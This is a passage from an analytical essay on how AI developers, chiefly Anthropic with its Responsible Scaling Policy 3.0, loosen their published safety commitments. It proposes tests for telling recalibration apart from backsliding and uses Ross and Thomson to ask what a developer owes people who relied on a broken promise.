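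One goal was to explore how Anthropic could work under extreme security, including isolated networks. The first phase, an inventory of the required components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, saying that the same resources would do more for safety if spent on a broad programme of smaller security improvements. This may well be right, but a company can describe almost any missed deadline this way, since a team that runs out of time has usually spent some of it on something else. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the May date.

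In October, Anthropic counted this goal as complete. It had built working prototypes, which the first phase did not require. The project's description also included physical security, but Anthropic had given it little attention "in favor of other work".

Another goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The target date was 1 October, and on 19 October Anthropic retired the goal after falling short of it in two ways. The company had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. A later check also found nothing. This looks like a recalibration supported by evidence. In the same log entry, Anthropic said it had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended, but gave no reason.

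Failing to follow a rule can be evidence that the rule is wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It could presumably have met the deadline by running worse tests, and it said the delay had produced better ones. A strict reading of the Roadmap's rule would still class the change as backsliding, because the company relaxed a deadline it had just missed.

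That is why the table includes the question of whether the developer would have loosened the requirement even if it could have met it. Outsiders can also compare the size of the change with the size of the problem. A three-day delay justifies a short grace period, but Anthropic needed its separate argument about rushed testing to justify doubling the interval.

### Acknowledgement and substitutes

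A company can acknowledge a change and still play it down, as Anthropic did when it called the insider footnote "minor". In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had "clarified" its deadline for publishing changes to Claude's Constitution. The deadline had been 90 days after an internal update. It is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, which happens later.

Meta gave readers even less information about its change. According to Zhu, by late March 2025 it had replaced its framework with a different file under the same version number. It had deleted a few words, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the capabilities of the most advanced ones, just those that exceed them. Someone who had downloaded the document earlier would have had no reason to check it again.

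Failing to announce a change does not prove a bad motive. One explanation Zhu considers is that changelog writers record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why companies fully announce a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings. Either an organisation's wish to look good or its staff's enthusiasm for the new measures would produce that pattern.

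A legal duty to give reasons may not lead developers to announce changes more fully. Developers did not fully announce 60 per cent of the material changes in three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

A developer can also easily offer a nominal substitute by replacing a requirement that outsiders could check with one they cannot. In Zhu's example, xAI had promised to release models only if they were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with a general statement that it applies risk acceptance criteria.

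The substitutes in version 3.0 have more content, but they work differently from the commitment they replaced. Williams and Freund expect that a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies release would not provoke the same reaction as a broken pause commitment. They suggest two additions that would have been fairly easy to make: a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted either without promising to pause, so the argument that a pause by one company is futile does not explain why it left them out.

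### Approval, symmetry and reversal

Independent approval is a weak safeguard if the developer can ignore a refusal, as Alcatel's committee found. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust seem suited to the role because they have no financial stake in the company. They can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but they cannot block a rewrite of the rules for all such decisions, because Anthropic only has to consult them about it.

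A developer can also choose an approver who is likely to agree, or withhold information that might lead to a refusal. Publishing what the approver saw and concluded would make both harder.

Zhu's counts give a rough measure of symmetry. In version 3.0 of the RSP, 56 existing commitments became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere, while 4 became stronger and 26 were new. In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the corresponding figures were 30, 2 and 10. By contrast, Google DeepMind strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 6 when it moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of its framework.

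Counts of promises are also the easiest evidence to inflate, because a developer can add a dozen small promises while dropping one large one. A developer is more convincing when it accepts a real burden because a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it made its new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

The period examined also matters. Six weeks before it introduced the insider footnote, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A reader who considers only the version that introduced the footnote would miss that addition, and the change would look one-sided.

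Reversal is rare in safety frameworks, and a developer can write a reversal clause that never takes effect, either by reserving the judgement about when it applies or by demanding evidence that nobody will have. Karnofsky says a later RSP may tighten the commitments about competitors if the old problems have mostly gone. The intention is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the company should act on it.

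### Four loosenings compared

The next table applies the tests to four loosenings. Three are familiar: version 3.0 of the RSP, the insider footnote and OpenAI's removal of persuasion. The fourth, which OpenAI left out of its April 2025 list of changes, made its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary.

| Test | RSP 3.0 | Insider footnote | Persuasion | Outside access |
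|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly: tests were more ambiguous than expected | No: arguments but no new finding | No: new criteria but no new finding | No reason given |
| Early announcement | Yes for the pause; no for the affirmative case | No: eight days before Anthropic announced ASL-3 | Unclear | No announcement |
| Execution | Partly: some requirements looked out of reach | Yes, on the reason given at the time | Yes | No reason given |
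| Acknowledgement | Partly: long on reasons, vague about the pause | Yes: old and new wording side by side | Yes | No |
| Substitute | Partly: Risk Reports and Roadmap | Partly: existing access controls | Partly: weaker measures | Little: a discretionary clause |
| Independent approval | No | No | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Symmetry | Little | Little in that version | Little | Little |
| Reversal | Partly: if careful competitors act or Anthropic leads | No | Partly: periodic review of categories | No |

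The timing of the persuasion change is hard to judge because nobody knows how soon the old limit would have blocked a release. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest grade at which the old framework allowed release. A more persuasive model might have exceeded that grade within months or not for years.

The two OpenAI changes differ most clearly in whether OpenAI acknowledged them. Both appeared in the same document on the same day, and very probably went through the same approval. OpenAI announced that it was removing persuasion from the framework, so people could debate the removal, but they could debate the change to outside access only after comparing the two versions line by line. OpenAI may have had a good reason for that change, but it has not begun to meet the burden of proof.

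The end of the pause commitment and the change to the insider footnote differ in timing. Anthropic changed the footnote when it was about to apply the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky's later explanation, that broader protection was unrealistic in the time available, makes the timing look worse. Of the three loosenings the companies explained, the footnote change looks most like backsliding, even though Anthropic was open about the wording and the immediate danger was small. If Anthropic was right that the protection was unnecessary, it could have said so in version 2.1, published six weeks earlier.

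Evidence favours version 3.0 over the other three. Anthropic says it discovered how ambiguous its tests were by running them, and other researchers had similar difficulty with tests of biological risk. But this evidence bears mainly on the thresholds and gives much less support for reducing Level 4 security from a commitment to a non-binding recommendation. Since a large revision can do well on one commitment and badly on another, outsiders should apply the tests for backsliding to each commitment separately.

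The execution test does little to separate the cases, because nearly any company that explains a loosening can find a reason other than its own failure. The substitute test separates them only when outsiders ask what the new measure does, since a company can almost always name one. The symmetry test, applied within a single revision, gives much the same result for all four cases.

Independent approval doesn't separate the four loosenings either, but for the opposite reason. As far as outsiders can tell, none of them needed the consent of someone who gained nothing from it. The test therefore can't rank past cases, but it could be valuable for future ones, because independent consent, unlike a plausible explanation, can't come from the developer alone.

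### Where the tests conflict

Announcing a change early is more candid, but the developer may have to decide with less evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic could warn people well before the old requirements applied, but it had to guess what competitors would do. By September, several of them had endorsed slowing down. In November, Anthropic reportedly declared that it had met its new AI-research threshold, which is close to the higher of the two research thresholds in the old policy. If the old threshold would have been met at about the same time, Anthropic could have waited until September, decided with much better information, and still given two months' notice.

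Against this, Karnofsky thought that the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's work every day, and that the last possible moment might come quite soon. Nobody in February could have known that the next seven months would be so informative. But a company can reduce the conflict by warning people early without changing the text early. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will have to drop a requirement. If it drops the requirement immediately, there is a 30 per cent chance that it did so needlessly. If it publishes the warning and waits, readers learn just as much, and it drops the requirement only if it has to. The drawback is that staff work for a time under a rule that may not last.

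Which tests matter most depends on the reason a developer gives. A developer that says a requirement was unnecessary should be able to show why, but it need not provide a substitute or promise to restore the requirement. Anthropic's original defence of the insider footnote is of this kind, so the lack of new protection would not count against the company if the defence were sound. If a developer says a requirement was necessary but out of reach, a substitute and a plan to restore the requirement matter a great deal. A developer that switches between the two reasons can avoid both sets of demands, so outsiders should hold it to the reason it gave when it made the change.

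Finally, the tests can put open developers at a disadvantage. Among the revisions that Zhu compared with a developer's own account, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has the smallest share of weakenings, not counting new commitments, but the company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Anthropic's critics got their material from the company itself, which printed both versions of the insider footnote, while OpenAI said nothing about outside access that critics could quote. If outsiders examine only the changes that companies disclose, a developer does best to disclose as little as possible. The presumption against loosening should therefore be strongest for changes that outsiders had to find for themselves.

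## What is owed after a justified loosening

A loosening can pass every test for recalibration and still leave the developer owing something to people who relied on the old text. Much of the quarrel over version 3.0 confuses whether Anthropic was right to drop the pause commitment with whether it owes anybody anything for dropping it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator 1a3orn observes that opponents of the change tend to talk about promises and duties, while its supporters talk about the greater good. Habryka answered that both are right.

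Suppose Nadia has promised to lend Tom her van on Saturday to move house. That morning her father falls ill, and she needs the van to take him to hospital. She is right to take it. But most people would expect her to ring Tom as soon as she can and, if he has to hire a van at short notice, to offer something towards the bill. If Tom complains that she never rang, she can't answer him by saying that her father's need was greater, because he isn't disputing that.

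### Duties that outlast a broken promise

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, explains such cases with the idea of a prima facie duty, one that a person must carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Keeping promises and relieving distress are both prima facie duties. When the second outweighs the first, the prima facie duty to keep the promise remains. The person who breaks it feels compunction, though not shame, and has a duty "to make up somehow" to the promisee. Ross also thinks that a small gain does not justify breaking a promise. If keeping it would do one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do someone else 1,001, he would keep it.

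In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. People infringe a right when they do what it forbids, and violate it only if they also act wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box whose owner is away. People who break the box open to save the child infringe the owner's rights without violating them, but they must at least offer to pay part of the cost afterwards. Thomson takes this as evidence that the owner had the right all along, since otherwise there would be nothing to pay for.

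In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) applies the same reasoning to promises. Someone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on it, and so must either keep it or take reasonable steps to prevent that person from losing by relying on it. If there is time, the promiser should give a warning and ask to be released beforehand, and otherwise should share the loss later. But if Thomson promises a student that she will be in her office at four, and he bets his house on it, she is not liable for the house. She also owes no compensation if nobody loses anything.

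Other philosophers think less is owed after a justified breach. Philippa Foot, whom Thomson quotes, would say she was sorry if she missed an appointment because she was helping an accident victim, but she would not apologise or make restitution for something that was not her fault. Thomson finds this cavalier, because it lets Foot make other people bear the full burden of her altruism. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects the general claim that people who infringe a right must compensate its holder, partly because of cases in which they are blameless. Shafer-Landau describes another view, on which the right had an exception from the start. On this view, if someone may enter a stranger's cabin in an emergency, the owner's right never covered emergencies, so the intruder has not infringed it.

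Anthropic could make the last argument more easily than the intruder can, because it wrote its exception into the RSP, which said that Anthropic could amend it. This is a good answer to someone who had only read the policy, but a poor one to someone who had heard from Anthropic's staff that the policy bound the company to a mast. Foot's exemption doesn't help much either, since it covers only people who are not at fault, and both Karnofsky and Thomas accept that Anthropic gave a misleading impression of how firm the policy was.

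Ross distinguishes duties of fidelity, which come from promises, from duties of reparation, which come from earlier wrongs. If Anthropic wrongly overstated its commitment in 2023, it owes something for the overstatement even if nobody had a right to the pause. Similarly, if Nadia had known since Monday that her father might need the van, and had told Tom not to book another, she would owe Tom more, although her decision on Saturday would be just as right.

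### Who relied on the old policy

Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but not because of its earlier commitment in the RSP. He argues that a company that paused for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He still wants Anthropic to answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to accept the consequences, including those for making a promise it was bound to break.

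What Anthropic owes depends on who relied on the promise and what they lost. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Thomas when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told its staff. Thomas replied that Ó hÉigeartaigh was assuming a formal decision of a kind companies rarely make. He partly conceded Ó hÉigeartaigh's list of the ways Anthropic had used the commitments.

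| How Anthropic allegedly used the commitments | Thomas's reply |
|---|---|
| To dismiss critics | He expects this happened, but thinks Hubinger's 2023 comment is a bad example |
| To recruit people worried about safety | He regrets any part he had in this, though he recalls being open that he thought a unilateral pause fairly unlikely |
| To argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have regulated | He asks how overstating the commitments could have made regulation less likely |
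| To attract safety-conscious investors (which Ó hÉigeartaigh had not confirmed) | No comment, except that an early funding round, the Series A, came well before the RSP |

Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who made important plans because of a promise. This matters on Thomson's view, because if nobody lost anything by relying on the pause commitment, Anthropic has nobody to compensate. But Anthropic is better placed than its critics to find out whether anyone did. It could ask everyone who joined between September 2023 and February 2026 what recruiters told them about the RSP and whether that affected their decision to join. If a company must take reasonable steps to protect people who relied on it, it should presumably start by finding out who they are.

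Some of the alleged reliance was collective, which makes individual accounts harder to produce. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared catastrophe saw RSPs as a compromise. They could accept companies going ahead, he says, because the companies would stop if they failed to meet their own conditions. Habryka says that in about 2023 people in AI safety had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down directly and building a system of tests and if-then commitments. He estimates that the second plan took up around 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding. Others in the discussion thought he was exaggerating, and one who works at METR objected that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety.

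Even if Habryka's estimate is right, Anthropic is responsible for only part of the loss. Those who chose the second plan were also counting on governments and on the science of testing models, and other companies had frameworks too. Like Thomson's student, they may also have relied too heavily on one assurance, because sceptics had warned that Anthropic could rewrite the policy. But some of Anthropic's own staff told the sceptics they were wrong, so the company cannot easily blame people whom its staff persuaded to trust the policy.

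### What Anthropic could owe them

Anthropic may have owed early notice to people who relied on the commitment. In Thomson's example, a manufacturer who learns that he cannot fill two orders must tell both customers promptly so that they can limit their losses. Staff could follow discussion of such a rewrite for more than a year, but Mowshowitz says he has confirmed that the board approved it only "very recently" before publication. Anthropic had no decision to announce until then, but it could have told job candidates that the pause commitment was under review. Someone who accepted an offer in autumn 2025 because of that commitment could have learned of the drafts only after joining, when she might already have turned down other jobs.

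The company also owes an admission that it overstated the commitment. Thomas and Karnofsky have both conceded something like this, but they were giving their own views. Kaplan, who as chief science officer is much closer to speaking for the company, denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn". Anthropic did say in its announcement that parts of its plan had failed, but that doesn't admit overstatement, because a plan can fail even if the company has described it accurately.

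Anthropic may also have to correct the impression it left. Williams and Freund write that the company made the pause commitment seem binding and failed to correct that impression. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the earlier belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says the company knew people were making major life decisions based on this belief, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

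Anthropic might reply that it never invited people to believe this. Thomson separates expectations that people invite from those they cause by accident, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried in which a man rents a flat because his neighbour and her friends regularly play chamber music. She has promised him nothing and may stop playing. But if she is about to stop and learns, before he signs the lease, that he is taking the flat for the music, she ought to tell him. A correction in 2026 comes too late for people who have already made their decisions, but it would still help anyone now considering a job at Anthropic or deciding how far to rely on its policies.

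The company also has to decide what to call its new undertakings. Others besides Thomas and Habryka argued over whether Anthropic may still say it is "committed" to something. Kaplan said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz objected that the company had just shown it would back out of commitments, and should never use the word again unless it was truly bound. Habryka's objection was more practical: he expected that if Anthropic failed to do what it had said and he complained that it had broken a commitment, its staff would point to Karnofsky's essay and tell him it had never been a commitment.

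However, if Anthropic called its undertakings intentions, it would give up the idea, which Thomas accepts, that its policies bind it while they are in force. Mowshowitz himself notes that statements are harder to criticise productively if they are not commitments. Anthropic could keep the word "commitment" and state beside each undertaking how it may change the terms and how much notice it will give. Readers would learn more from "We will publish a Risk Report every six months, and will give 90 days' notice before changing this" than from either "we are committed" or "we intend". Nadia could likewise have told Tom that the van was his to use unless her father needed it.

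Finally, Anthropic could owe the public more effort to bring about regulation, since it gave the lack of regulation as a reason for the change. Thomson describes the payment for the broken box as a way of sharing the cost of saving the child, so that the owner does not bear all of it. Anthropic defends version 3.0 as better for the world than a promise to pause unilaterally. By not pausing, it would also keep its customers and its place at the frontier, while the public would bear the risk. It seems fair for Anthropic to use some of what it gains to reduce that risk. It accepted a similar exchange in its 2024 escape clause, which paired lower safeguards with lobbying for regulation.

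People disagree about how much Anthropic has done to support outside checks. Karnofsky wrote in his essay that society cannot leave AI safety up to the companies, and one reader complained that such an important point got only one sentence, deep in a long document. A defender replied that version 3.0 was a step towards outside checks, since Anthropic now publishes its risks, says what the whole industry should do and is looking for outside reviewers. Another participant found the company's public statements on regulation evasive. Amodei's essay of September 2026, seven months after the change, came closer to what the critics had asked for by calling on governments to cooperate on the pace of AI. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic also help create independent organisations that could review Risk Reports. Anthropic could show that there is demand for such organisations by promising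 to work with them.

### Blame and the incentives it creates

If people punish a company for openly loosening a commitment, other companies may learn to promise little, as Karnofsky fears, or to loosen their own commitments silently. But if nobody punishes loosening, a company that expects to break its promises can make them as freely as one that expects to keep them.

These concerns conflict. Suppose, for example, that a developer gains 5 units of goodwill by promising to pause. A careful developer estimates a 20 per cent chance that it will later drop the promise, and a careless one estimates 90 per cent.

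| Penalty for openly dropping the promise | Careful developer's expected net gain | Careless developer's expected net gain | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 10 | 3 | −4 | Only the careful one |
| 30 | −1 | −22 | Neither |

With no penalty, outsiders can't tell from a promise which kind of developer made it. With a penalty of 30, the objection is right, because even the careful developer stays silent. A penalty of 10 discourages only promises that the developer expects to break. Some of the caution that Karnofsky fears would therefore be useful, because developers would leave out requirements they doubt anyone can meet.

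A developer's incentive to hide a change depends on how often outsiders discover hidden changes. If they discover half, a developer facing a penalty of 10 for an open change will prefer silence unless the penalty for a hidden change, if discovered, is more than 20. If they discover nine in ten, that penalty need only be a little over 11. So critics can encourage openness without excusing every open change, either by comparing versions of frameworks more carefully or by reacting much more strongly to changes that a company tried to hide.

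Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for its candour while still insisting that it broke promises people had relied on. One of his readers went further and stopped taking any of Anthropic's corporate statements at face value, preferring to expect the worst and sometimes be pleasantly surprised. This reaction is understandable, but Anthropic gains nothing by being candid with someone who no longer believes it.

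Critics could also blame the company less if it does what it owes. A company that warned people early, admitted that it had overstated its commitment and worked for the missing regulation would then lose less trust than one that did none of this. Williams and Freund expect Anthropic's chances of rebuilding trust to depend on whether it follows through on its new policy.

None of this applies to a developer that never promises to pause. It breaks no promise by going ahead and has no promisees to compensate. But it may still be endangering people, and unless critics blame it for that, only developers that make promises will face a penalty.
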